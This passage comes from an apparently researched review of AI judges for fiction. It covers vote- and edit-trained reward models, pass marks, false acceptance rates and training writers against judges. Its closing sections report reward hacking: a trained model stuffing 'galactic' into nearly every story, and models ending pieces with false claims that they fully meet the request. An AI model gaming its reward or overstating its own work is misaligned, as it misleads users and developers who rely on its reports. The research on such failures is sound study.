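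Of the two generative judges, one only names the better story. The other, trained to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, writes an explanation first, and it was 6 points less accurate. Larger versions improved only to 74%. Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. Another possibility is that the judge learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its explanations, which could have lowered its accuracy because GPT-4.1 matched the votes only 70% of the time. Explanations that discussed the plot tended to accompany correct verdicts, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

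Fein and colleagues also looked at which features won votes. Winning stories more often showed the protagonist's inner thoughts, used witty or darkly funny dialogue, or included jokes about the story being a story. Losing ones more often explained an invented world at length or kept closely to a first-person narrator. The researchers read 50 pairs themselves and found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. For a prompt that asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, the winning reply described a singer who steps through velvet curtains to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. The voters' taste seems coherent, but editors of a literary magazine might not share it.

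People wrote all of these stories, but the judge also ranked sets of 64 stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. When 46 paid participants in the United States and Britain compared the stories it ranked highest and lowest, they preferred the highest-ranked one 56.4% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in this test.

A result of 56% is modest for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, but disagreement among the readers may explain some of the shortfall. If they agreed as little as the 516 lay readers in the imitation experiment did, even a perfect judge would match an individual reader's choice at most about 64% of the time.

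### Learning from professional edits

Votes show which of two stories readers preferred, but the stories may have nothing in common except the prompt. Edits are more precise: when a professional writer revises a paragraph, the wording improves and the content stays much the same, so the changes show what the writer thought was wrong.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used this idea to train their Writing Quality Reward Model on data from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by language models. Professional writers edited the paragraphs, making about eight changes in each to fix faults such as clichés, redundancy and a lack of subtext. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

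The researchers trained several models on 1,000 of these pairs. The most accurate was ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't write it. It learned to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict each paragraph's score. The second task ties its scores to a fixed scale, which Bradley-Terry scores lack, so a 6 should mean roughly what it meant in the training data.

To test the judge on new drafts, the researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 pieces of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, trained on the LAMP edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The judge scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the original. For each piece, three writers from a group of nine professionals ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision without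 seeing the scores.

The revision the judge preferred had an average rank of 1.58 (lower is better), compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen revision and 2.26 for the first draft. About three quarters of the improvement over the first draft therefore came from the judge's choice of revision, and the rest came from revising.

Overall, the writers' preferences matched the judge's scores 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with the judge 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was more than 3 points. A developer can use the size of the gap to decide when to trust the judge and when to ask a person.

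The scores are less convincing as absolute grades. The training data contained no good human writing except as edits to AI drafts, so Chakrabarty and colleagues later added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models working from short prompts medians between 4.8 and 6.6. But every wholly human paragraph in its training data had a score of at least 7.5, so a judge that only distinguished human prose from AI prose could have produced the same gap.

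### Two judges on the same tests

Both groups tested their judges on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which Chakrabarty and colleagues built from five collections of paired texts. The table shows the accuracy of the judge trained on edits and of the judge Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes.

| Collection | What it compares | Trained on edits | Trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors and AI imitations | 99.8% | 50.2% |
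| Art or Artifice | Stories by people and models | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | Two human passages | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts, judged by the public | 51.0% | 53.8% |

The judge trained on votes did much better than guessing only when people had written both passages, as in its training data. It couldn't tell an acclaimed author's writing from an AI imitation, or an AI draft from a professional's improved version of it. Its 78% score on Reddit stories is therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge a chatbot's fiction.

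The judge trained on edits averages 74.3% across the five collections, but 67.9% without Synthetic Mirror. In that collection, the correct answer is always the human author's passage, and the AI detector Pangram scored 100%. The judge does more than detect AI, since it scored 67.3% on pairs of human passages, where Pangram scored 47.3%. But OpenAI's o1 did just as well on those pairs with no special training.

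Neither judge did much better than chance on LM Arena, where models wrote both texts. The public's choices there may be too noisy to predict well, and the best general-purpose model, o3, reached only 59.6%. The experiment with nine writers is better evidence that the judge trained on edits can choose among AI drafts, because expert readers compared the kind of revisions the judge was meant to rank. Reward models trained for general use are a riskier choice because they averaged only 58% on WritingPreferenceBench's pairs of AI texts.

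### Judges that reason before choosing

Training the LitBench judge on copied reasoning made it worse, but a different training method had better results. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. It reads two continuations, discusses qualities such as coherence and originality, and picks one.

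The researchers took more than 4,000 pairs of continuations and had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain which continuation was better, showing it each pair in both orders. They kept an explanation only if Gemini chose the same continuation both times and the choice matched the human label. This left about 1,400 pairs, and they trained the judge to imitate the explanations.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, used the remaining pairs and extra pairs on which several leading models agreed in both orders. The judge now wrote its own reasoning and received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers gave more weight to confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers, and less to answers the judge already got right easily.

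Professional screenwriters had labelled 500 other pairs for testing.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry judge (Qwen2.5 32B) | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, untrained | 62.0% |
| Generative judge (Qwen2.5 32B), after imitation | 63.1% |
| The same judge, after reinforcement learning | 68.3% |

Training the judge to imitate explanations made it only slightly better than the untrained models. It gained another 5 points when training rewarded correct verdicts and let it reason in its own way. This may help explain the LitBench result, where training used only imitation.

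The low score for Li and colleagues' Bradley-Terry judge is harder to explain, because Fein and colleagues found no advantage for generative judges. Fein and colleagues' Bradley-Terry judge was trained on about ten times as many human-labelled pairs and didn't have to check a continuation against an outline. Li and colleagues' judge may have been a weak baseline because it was trained on so much less data.

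It is also unclear whose taste the generative judge learned. Li and colleagues say in their main text that professional screenwriters labelled the first 4,000 pairs, but in an appendix that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the preference data. In both accounts, screenwriters labelled the test pairs, so the 68.3% still measures agreement with experts. With 500 pairs, its margin of error is about 4 points. Their description of the test set doesn't specify whether people or models wrote the continuations.

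In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a step in which the judge writes its own criteria for each request, then uses them to compare two texts. The criteria might be atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The researchers trained the judge on LitBench's training pairs and about 6,000 examples of Chinese greetings, often swapping the order of the texts so that it couldn't rely on position.

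Their largest judge, based on Qwen3-8B, reached 80.7% on LitBench, up from 68.8% before training. A version with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 47.7% to 72.8%, about the same score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The largest judge scored 99.4% on the greetings, but that test was easy, since the untrained model had already scored 94.4%.

The 80.7% is the highest of these results on LitBench, but it doesn't prove that the criteria helped, because Qwen3-8B was a much better judge than Fein and colleagues' Llama model before either was trained. Training Qwen3-8B on the same pairs with and without the criteria would be a fairer comparison.

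Wei and colleagues also describe LitBench's labels as expert annotations, although they are Reddit votes. In one place they describe the results as agreement with commercial AI judges, but the scores they list for those judges come from Fein and colleagues, who compared the judges with Reddit votes. The 80.7% therefore appears to measure how well the judge predicts what Reddit users like. The test did not measure literary expertise, and Reddit users wrote all the stories in it.

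### Teaching a judge how experts reason

The reasoning in both the LitBench and Li experiments came from other models. Zou and Xu tried to record the reasoning of experts, who often skip steps that seem obvious to them. An interviewer asks a creative expert about particular decisions in a story and follows up until the expert has nothing more to add. The interviewer listens for what the author intended, how the audience would react, and whether people would really behave as they do in the story.

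An hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 examples. In a typical example, the expert leans towards one choice, notices a complication and settles on another, so the model can learn how a particular fact changes a decision. Zou and Xu turned to conversations after an elaborate rubric failed. Their annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work but couldn't assign the problem to any one of the rubric's categories.

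Zou and Xu trained their small model on these examples in less than six minutes, but the evidence that it became a better judge is weak. They tested it on the same 20 literary pairs at seven points in training and used those results to choose the best point, where the result was barely significant. Only two of the seven results had p-values below 0.05, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven times. The paper doesn't report pairwise accuracy, so its result can't be compared with those of the other judges.

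Zou and Xu argue that the training should also improve the model's writing, because a language model uses the same probabilities to assess a text and to produce one. They proposed checking this on passages from published works, where a better-trained model should assign a higher probability to the author's actual next passage. The training instead lowered these probabilities for both fiction and non-fiction. They attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's probabilities. That may be right, but the check doesn't support their claim about writing. The interview method may still be useful, and experts could test this by comparing the model's verdicts with their own.

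### One reader's taste

All these judges try to learn a preference that many people share, but an editor at a small magazine might prefer one that predicts the editor's own decisions. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, tried to build such a judge from the Torrance study's 48 stories. They used three experts' answers for each story on five of the study's yes/no tests, including originality of form and of theme, for a total of 720 answers with written explanations.

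The method uses two models. The first estimates how an expert will answer, then measures how much that estimate changes when it is given the expert's explanation. It is also trained to identify which expert wrote each explanation, so that it learns their individual habits. The second model uses the size of the change, the story and the question to predict yes or no.

With Qwen 7B, the predictions had a kappa of 0.43 with the experts' answers, compared with 0.17 for a model trained to produce the verdict and explanation directly. The correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 saw only one example of the expert's judgments, while the trained judge learned from about 576 answers.

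A more basic problem is that the formula needs the expert's explanation to calculate the shift, but the description of the judge in use mentions only the story and the question. An explanation that calls a story derivative reveals the expert's verdict. If the judge saw such explanations during the test, the results would be weak evidence that it can predict an expert's opinion of a new story.

The judge may also not have been tested on new stories. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues split the 720 answers into training and test sets at random, keeping the balance of yes and no, so answers about the same story could appear in both sets. In another test, they trained the judge on four questions and tested it on the fifth, but it had still seen the experts' other answers about those stories. An expert who found a story unoriginal in form would often find it unoriginal in thought too. To show that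 a judge has learned one reader's taste, researchers would have to test it on stories it has never seen and check that it predicts that reader's answers better than other readers' answers.

### Votes, edits or experts?

Votes are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but they also reflect humour, the author's reputation and the tastes of the people who vote. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A judge trained on these users' votes suits a website that wants popular stories, but it may reject a quiet story that a literary editor would accept.

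A judge can learn about faults from edits, including many that are common in AI prose. But the LAMP paragraphs are at most 400 words long, and an editor who improves a sentence doesn't usually replace the plot. A judge trained on these edits could approve a well-phrased story whose plot doesn't develop.

Experts can judge a whole story, but their time is expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 for every ten sets of three texts they ranked. Each ranking gives three pairs, so a pair cost about $3.30. At that rate, having one expert judge each of LitBench's training pairs would cost about $146,000, and most of its stories are longer than the paragraphs those writers ranked.

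A developer who can afford only a few hundred expert judgments should probably keep them for testing. They would have little influence as training data alongside tens of thousands of votes, but a test of 500 pairs can show whether a judge that does well on votes or edits also agrees with experts. The test pairs should resemble the ones the judge will be used on. If it will choose among drafts by one model, the experts should compare drafts by that model, including pairs in which both drafts are competent.

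## Can a model reject its own weak drafts?

Most tests of trained judges require them to pick the better of two texts, so one wins even if an editor would reject both. To reject a whole batch, a judge has to compare each draft with a standard that doesn't depend on the other drafts.

### How much does choosing help?

Many people can recognise a gripping novel but could never write one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that language models can also recognise better writing than they can produce. A model has to search through a vast number of possible texts to write a good story, but it only has to assess the text in front of it to judge one.

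The *generation-verification gap* is V − G, where G is the average quality of a single draft and V is the average quality of the draft the model picks from N of its own. If a model's drafts average 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its chosen drafts average 0.56, the gap is 0.06. A positive gap means the model chooses better than chance, though the chosen drafts may still be poor.

The researchers looked for the gap in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and kept the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with others for the same prompt. Even with only two drafts, the chosen story won more than half of these comparisons. The win rate rose as N increased and was higher for the larger model at every N.

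Using GPT-5.2 as the measure of quality weakens this result considerably. Motwani and colleagues treat its judgments as correct, but it did little better than guessing on Chen and colleagues' creative pairs. If Qwen and GPT-5.2 both favor polished prose, GPT-5.2 could prefer the drafts Qwen picks even when they aren't better stories. The experiment shows that a small model can pick the draft a larger model will prefer. The best evidence that selection can satisfy experts still comes from the judge trained on professional edits.

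Motwani and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two drafts, the gap equals the average difference in quality between the drafts multiplied by how far the judge's chance of picking the better one exceeds 50%. That chance is an average that gives more weight to pairs with larger differences. Suppose two drafts differ by 2 points out of 10 on average, and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time regardless of the difference. Choosing then gains 2 × 0.15, or 0.3 points, compared with 1 point for a perfect judge.

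The gain from choosing among drafts disappears if they are all equally dull, however skilled the judge is. It becomes negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse draft.

### Training on the model's own choices

Motwani and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B's judgments to train it, with an unchanged copy of the model as the judge. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote eight stories, and the copy compared every pair on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's reward for each criterion was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps until there were 13, partly to make the judge harder to exploit.

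Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories by the trained and original models, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. The rewards came from the original model's own comparisons, so those comparisons must have contained some information about what people like. This supports a real gap only indirectly, because the annotators compared two models and never judged the drafts that Qwen had selected.

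Three AI judges also graded the stories out of 100 and compared them in pairs.

| AI judge | Grade: original model | Grade: trained model | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 | 65.4% |

Claude picked the trained model's stories in most comparisons but gave them slightly lower grades. AI judges' grades are a doubtful measure of literary quality, but none of these judges' grades indicated that training had turned a weak writer into a strong one. Winning 70% of comparisons with an earlier version of itself doesn't show that a model's stories are good.

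The reward can't show that a whole batch is weak, because the average share of wins in any group of eight stories is one half, whether the stories are all excellent or all terrible. But when the researchers replaced the comparisons with absolute scores, the trained model's win rate on a separate fiction test, judged by GPT-5.2, fell from 73.9% to 55.7%.

On medical questions, absolute scores improved the model's results by 13.4%, almost as much as the 14.6% from comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check. A judge can see whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but deciding whether a story has a clear plot is more subjective. Rejecting weak drafts requires absolute judgments, so it is probably harder in fiction than in medicine.

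### The best of sixteen drafts

If a model writes 16 drafts and keeps the one that a judge scores highest, the gain in true quality is on average about 1.77r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the drafts' true quality. This assumes that scores and quality both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The best of 16 random values from such a distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and choosing by the judge's scores achieves r times that gain.

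| Number of drafts | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.7 | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 1.64 | 2.34 |

A better judge improves the selected draft more than extra drafts do. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, going from 16 to 64 drafts improves the selected draft by only 0.17 standard deviations. Raising the correlation to 0.7 with the same 16 drafts improves it by 0.71.

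The relevant correlation is among drafts for the same prompt. It was only 0.27 for GPT-5 in Landesberg's experiment with chatbot answers, so the column for 0.3 may be closer to ordinary practice.

Suppose that a model's drafts of a scene average 4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and that an editor accepts nothing below 7. From 16 drafts, a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the drafts' quality will pick one that rates 5.2 on average, and a perfect judge will pick one that rates 5.8. There is only a 2% chance that any of the 16 reaches 7, so the right decision is nearly always to reject them all. If the standard deviation were 2, that chance would be 67%, so a writer with a weak batch may gain more from trying very different approaches than from choosing more carefully.

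*Human Perception at a Red Light*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes using GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 to try to improve a poem by K. A. Hays. In the poem, a driver waiting at a red light watches a child play a street piano. The model brainstormed ten versions, rated them and kept three, including a sonnet and a "split-screen" poem that alternates lines from a machine and a person. Kimi, Claude and Gemini models criticised the three poems, and GPT-5.4 Pro revised them.

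The author thought the poems had improved and preferred the final split-screen version to the original, but called the results "good, but not memorable". GPT-5.4 Pro rated the sonnet about as highly as the split-screen poem, while the author found the sonnet routine and boring. All the versions stayed close to the ideas in Hays's poem. One change replaced her sparrow with a grackle, which was more interesting but played the same role in the poem. In the author's view, revision improved the lines without widening the range of possible poems. This is one person's opinion of three poems, but it fits the calculation, since a judge can't choose a great poem that the model hasn't written.

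### Revising instead of rejecting

When every draft is weak, a system can revise one. *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1-mini as a team of script reviewers and editors. Four reviewers first assess the whole script for engagement, character, theme and narrative. Four more then review each scene for dialogue, description, plot and consistent character behavior. If a suggestion for one scene conflicts with the plan for the whole script, the system follows the plan. Editors then make the changes, and the process repeats.

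The researchers tested the system on 100 scripts and stories, most of them by earlier AI systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the originals an average grade of 55.2 out of 100 and the revisions 84.6. The system used the same kind of score to decide when to stop, revising until several attempts in a row failed to add at least one point. Keeping whichever version scores highest tends to inflate the final grade, because some of the gains will be scoring errors in that version's favor.

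Forty-two professional scriptwriters confirmed that the scripts improved. They compared versions blind, with three voting on each pair. They preferred the revised version to the original in 86% of pairs for narrative structure and 92% for the presentation of scenes, with character and dialogue in between. They also preferred it to revisions that Gemini 2.5 Pro made without the team of reviewers, by 58% to 11% for structure, with the rest ties.

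The scriptwriters weren't asked whether they would recommend any of the scripts, so they didn't confirm that the revisions deserved 84.6. One of the paper's examples also raises doubts. The paper praises a revision of a Harry Potter scene for putting characters' inner thoughts into the dialogue, such as Voldemort's reflection on his mother's love. Many script editors would prefer an actor to suggest such a thought without saying it.

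The system also has no minimum score. It stops revising when the score stops rising and gives the writer the script as finished work, whether that score is 86 or 60. When Xie and colleagues applied the same rule to other models, GPT-4o's revisions stopped improving at an average of 58.6, only about 3 points above the originals.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, tried a method closer to academic peer review. Three copies of a model, each with a different persona, write science fiction stories of about 300 words. Each copy criticises the others' drafts, then revises its own without seeing the others' revisions. The researchers hid the revisions because they expected that writers who keep reading one another's work would grow more alike.

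With Llama 3.2 3B as the writer, GPT-4o's average grade across five qualities rose from 3.5 out of 5 for a story written in one attempt to 4.0 after blind review. An alternative in which the copies read and discussed one another's drafts reached 3.8. Nine students also gave the blind-review stories an average of 4.0, but they didn't grade the single-attempt stories or those from the other methods, so their grades can't confirm the improvement.

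GPT-4o seems well calibrated here, since its average grade for each quality was within 0.02 points of the students'. Its grades for individual stories correlated with theirs at 0.61 to 0.69. However, the students' average grades for most stories were close to 4, so a judge that gave every story a 4 would have had almost the same average. The single-attempt stories would have been a much better test of rejection, because GPT-4o's grades for them varied four or five times as much. Some of those grades were evidently low, but nobody checked whether they went to the weak stories.

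### What rejection requires

Suppose a production company receives 1,000 scripts, of which 50 are good. Even a judge that passes 80% of the good scripts and only 20% of the weak ones would leave the company with 40 good scripts and 190 weak ones.

Most of the scripts the judge passes are weak because weak scripts are so common. If half of the 1,000 scripts were good, the same judge would pass 400 good ones and 100 weak ones, so 80% of the scripts it passed would be good. With only 50 good scripts, that figure is 17%. A judge that works well on a shortlist may therefore fail on unsorted submissions, or on a model's drafts if the model rarely writes a good one.

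The most important figure is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of weak work that the judge passes. Cutting it from 20% to 5% would leave about 48 weak scripts alongside the 40 good ones. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a program that rejected every script would be right about 95% of the time, while the original judge is right 80% of the time.

Raising the pass mark lowers the false acceptance rate, but it also rejects more good scripts. We can estimate how many by using the same normal distribution as for the 16 drafts. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, and whose pass mark accepts 80% of the best 50 scripts, will also accept about 18% of the rest. This is very similar to the company's judge. If the company raised the mark until only 5% of weak scripts passed, about half of the good ones would fail.

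| Judge | Good scripts passed | Weak scripts passed | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Original, with a higher pass mark | about 25 | about 48 | 34% |
| Better judge | 40 | about 48 | 46% |

A judge with a correlation of 0.7 is very useful for choosing among 16 drafts but poor at rejecting weak ones. To reject them well, it would need a correlation of about 0.9.

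A single human reader might not do better. If any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.4, one expert's ratings will correlate at only about 0.63 with the average of a very large panel. This is a good reason to have more than one person read a script before accepting it.

The studies by Motwani, Xie and Li and their colleagues all measured improvement, but none reported how many weak drafts the judge would have accepted. In Tutone and colleagues' study, one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity. If any of them were uncreative, its false acceptance rate for creativity was 100%, whatever the pass mark.

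### Setting the pass mark

To set a pass mark, a developer first collects scripts like those the judge will see. Several experts independently decide whether each script is good enough, and they may reject them all. The judge then scores the same scripts, and the developer counts how many good and weak ones would pass at each possible mark.

The best pass mark depends on whether it is worse to reject a good draft or accept a weak one. A competition that promises every entrant a fair reading should choose a low mark, since rejecting a good script is its worst error. A website that publishes stories automatically should choose a high one. A rubric with several dimensions may also need minimum scores on individual dimensions.

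The developer should then test the chosen mark on scripts that weren't used to choose it, because a mark that looks ideal on one set may look that way partly by luck. The test needs many weak scripts. If the judge rejects all 20 weak scripts, its actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as 14%. It would have to reject about 60 out of 60 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If it accepted 15 out of 300, the actual rate would probably be between 3% and 8%.

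The developer has to repeat the procedure whenever the judge's model or instructions change, or when the writing it scores changes. A pass mark set on amateur screenplays may be far too easy for a new language model to reach, because the model's weak scripts are more fluent than an amateur's.

### Plainly bad and nearly good examples

A judge trained only on good writing has no examples of what it should reject. If a developer adds only plainly bad work, such as incoherent stories or scripts with broken formatting, the judge can learn to detect those faults and pass everything else. It may still score very well on a test with the same kind of bad work. But most weak drafts by current models are fluent and correctly formatted, so the judge could pass them.

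The judge therefore also needs work that almost succeeded. It could use scripts that readers rejected for the writing in the last round of a competition, or paragraphs from before and after a professional edit. An editor could also make two versions of one scene, such as the kitchen scene with and without Ruth's reason for signing the contract. The dialogue and setting would stay the same, so the judge couldn't get the answer right by rewarding a witty quarrel about a teapot.

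Training a judge only on near misses and other competent drafts isn't enough either. It may score ornate nonsense unpredictably because nothing in its training resembled it. The judge needs plainly bad examples to learn what deserves the lowest scores, and nearly good ones to learn where the pass mark is.

The good and bad examples should differ only in quality. If people wrote all the good examples and models wrote all the bad ones, the judge may learn to recognise AI writing, then pass a dull script by a person and reject a fine one by a model. Each group should include human and AI writing, long and short texts, and plain and elaborate styles.

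### A standard that writers didn't share

Even a carefully chosen pass mark depends on whose idea of quality it reflects. Google DeepMind discovered this when it showed writers Fabula, its app that helps people plan and write stories.

They wanted to compare many versions of the app without asking people to read every story, so they built an automatic rater and assumed it could stand in for human readers. The rater uses 63 statements about good stories, mostly drawn from textbooks on fiction and drama. One is that the story has a clear, identifiable climax. For each statement, Gemini 2.0 Flash writes an argument for every possible rating from 1 to 5, then rates how well the story fits. The story's score is the average of these ratings.

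*Fabula* reports that the rater's preferences between pairs of screenplays correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators, and that an improved version reached 0.83. The developers used the rater's scores to guide their work on the app.

They then asked 42 experts, including playwrights, screenwriters and academics, what they thought of Fabula. Many liked how it structured a story. One said it was "really good at setting scenes" but "not great at dialogue". Others called its writing "generic" or "corny". A screenwriter said quality meant "piercing the predictable version", and two other participants wanted an "absurdity dial" or more non sequiturs.

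Some of the rater's statements concern original twists, but it also rewards consistency and clear goals. The developers acknowledge that it might filter out the oddities that experienced writers use as a starting point. They suggest its preferences suit novices better.

The high correlation is compatible with the writers' complaints because the annotators had to choose one of two screenplays, even if they found both generic. Fabula's method of improving a draft has the same limitation. At each stage, it can generate several candidates, have a model list their strengths and weaknesses, and keep the highest-rated one, but as described it has no option to reject them all.

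The app now uses the 63 statements to suggest improvements to a writer's script. This is a safer use of the rater than setting a pass mark, because the writer can ignore the suggestions.

### When to ask a person

A developer can set two score thresholds for an AI judge. The judge rejects work below the lower one, accepts work above the higher one and refers everything in between to a person. If the judge's high scores are unreliable, the developer can remove the higher threshold and have a person review everything the judge doesn't reject.

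A person should review some work whatever its score. If the verdict changes when the judge scores the same script again, or if two unrelated judges disagree, the score isn't reliable enough to use. A person should also review work unlike anything in the test set, such as a story told through a shopping list, and any script that fails only because of something the writer may have done on purpose.

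A model that judges its own drafts also needs a way to stop. After a fixed number of attempts, it could show the writer its best draft and report that none reached the pass mark. The writer can then change the idea or supply new material, which may help more than further revision.

With 1,000 submissions, the company's original judge would be more useful for filtering scripts than for editing them. People would read the 230 scripts it passed and skip the other 770, saving more than three quarters of the reading. But they would miss the ten good scripts among those 770. Reading a random tenth of the rejected scripts would find only one of the ten on average, so a company that can't accept losing them has to lower the passing mark and read more.

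## What happens when a writer is trained against an AI judge?

Using an AI judge to filter submissions doesn't change them, but training a model on the judge's scores changes what the model writes. A fault that hardly matters when the judge scores ordinary stories can then spread to almost every story the model produces.

### One step of training

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several drafts for the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and a program subtracts the group's average from each score to get that draft's advantage. For example, if four drafts score 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 and 8.5, the average is 7.0 and their advantages are −1.0, −0.5, 0 and +1.5.

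The program then adjusts the model to make it more likely to write the fourth draft and less likely to write the first two. The score doesn't show which part of the fourth draft earned it, so every word gets the same credit. If the draft won because of its dialogue but also opened with a sunrise, the model becomes slightly more likely to write sunrises. Over many groups this usually evens out, because sunrises turn up in losing drafts too, unless the judge scores drafts with sunrises higher.

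The model writes new drafts and the cycle repeats. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran this cycle for 200 steps in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Each step used 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, for a total of more than 100,000 stories.

### Why a good judge can fail

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the text's true quality, the judge's biases and random error. Random error largely cancels out over thousands of drafts, but a bias shifts scores in the same direction every time, so training can reinforce the writing it favors.

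Suppose a judge gives an extra half point to any story containing the word "galactic", and 1 ordinary story in 100 contains it. In a test on random pairs, about 2% of the pairs have the word in only one story, so the bias can't lower the judge's pairwise accuracy by more than 2 points. A developer would probably never notice the bias.

In training, about five of the 512 stories in the first step contain the word, and each gets the extra half point. The word becomes a little more common in the next step, so more stories get the bonus. Once nearly every story contains the word, it no longer gives any story an advantage, but it stays because a story without it would score half a point lower. The judge's test set contained no stories like these, so its accuracy on that set is weak evidence of how well it judges them.

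### The "galactic" stories

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, against a judge that Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. The judge's scores rose steadily, but scores on EQ-Bench's creative writing test, which was not used in the training, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The habit also affected the reasoning that the model writes before each story. The share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, a Reddit forum, rose from 1% to 59%, although the judge scored only the stories.

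A single story set in space may be perfectly good. The problem is that all the stories are set in space, which a judge that reads one story at a time can't detect. No people read the stories, so the only evidence that quality fell is another AI judge's verdict. But anyone can count how often a word appears, so the loss of variety is certain even if its effect on quality isn't.

### Stories that praise themselves

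Training can also reward text that isn't part of the story. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe models that end a piece with a long explanation of how perfectly it meets the request, even when it doesn't. They trained two versions of the base model Qwen3-32B, one with a scalar reward model and the other, called Writing-Zero, with a generative reward model that compares two texts. The table also includes a model that their company had trained by imitation.

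| Training | Average length | Average length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise generative judge (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 |
| Imitation only | 1,251 | 125 |

The paper doesn't state the unit, but its data are mainly Chinese, so the figures are probably characters or tokens rather than English words. If the total includes the explanation, explanation made up 22% of the output from the model trained on the scalar scores, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

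Writing-Zero's judge reads two drafts, writes criteria suited to the request, criticises both and scores each from 0 to 10. The program picks one draft from the group at random and compares the others with it, to avoid comparing every pair. A draft gets +1 if it scores higher than the chosen draft and −1 if it doesn't. Jia and colleagues considered using a good draft from an earlier round as the reference, but the improving model's drafts would soon have beaten it every time.

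When a random reference is unusually bad or good, nearly every draft wins or loses, and the model learns little from the comparison. The program therefore skips a prompt when the results are too lopsided. In a group of 16 drafts, it uses a prompt with a 12 to 4 split but skips one with a 13 to 3 split.

The generative judge worked better in training but was less accurate on ordinary pairs. On 1,036 examples of cultural and creative writing, it reached 57.5% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. A developer who chose the judge with the higher test score would have chosen the scalar model, whose writer went wrong. However, Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and the way they turned scores into rewards, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

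Some of the scalar-trained model's output eventually became gibberish. Yet the model scored 8.87 out of 10 on the AI-judged WritingBench, the highest of any model compared. On the company's own test, it scored 2.83, well below Writing-Zero's 3.84. A rising score on an outside benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that training has gone well.

Human evaluators compared a related model, Writing-R1, with the imitation-trained model to which Jia and colleagues had applied the pairwise method to make it. They rated Writing-R1 better in 47 of 166 cases, worse in 13 and the same in the rest. Against a version trained with the scalar judge, Writing-R1 was rated better in 28 cases and worse in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These human ratings support training against a judge, but they don't establish that the pairwise judge was better than the scalar one.

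### Planting a bias on purpose

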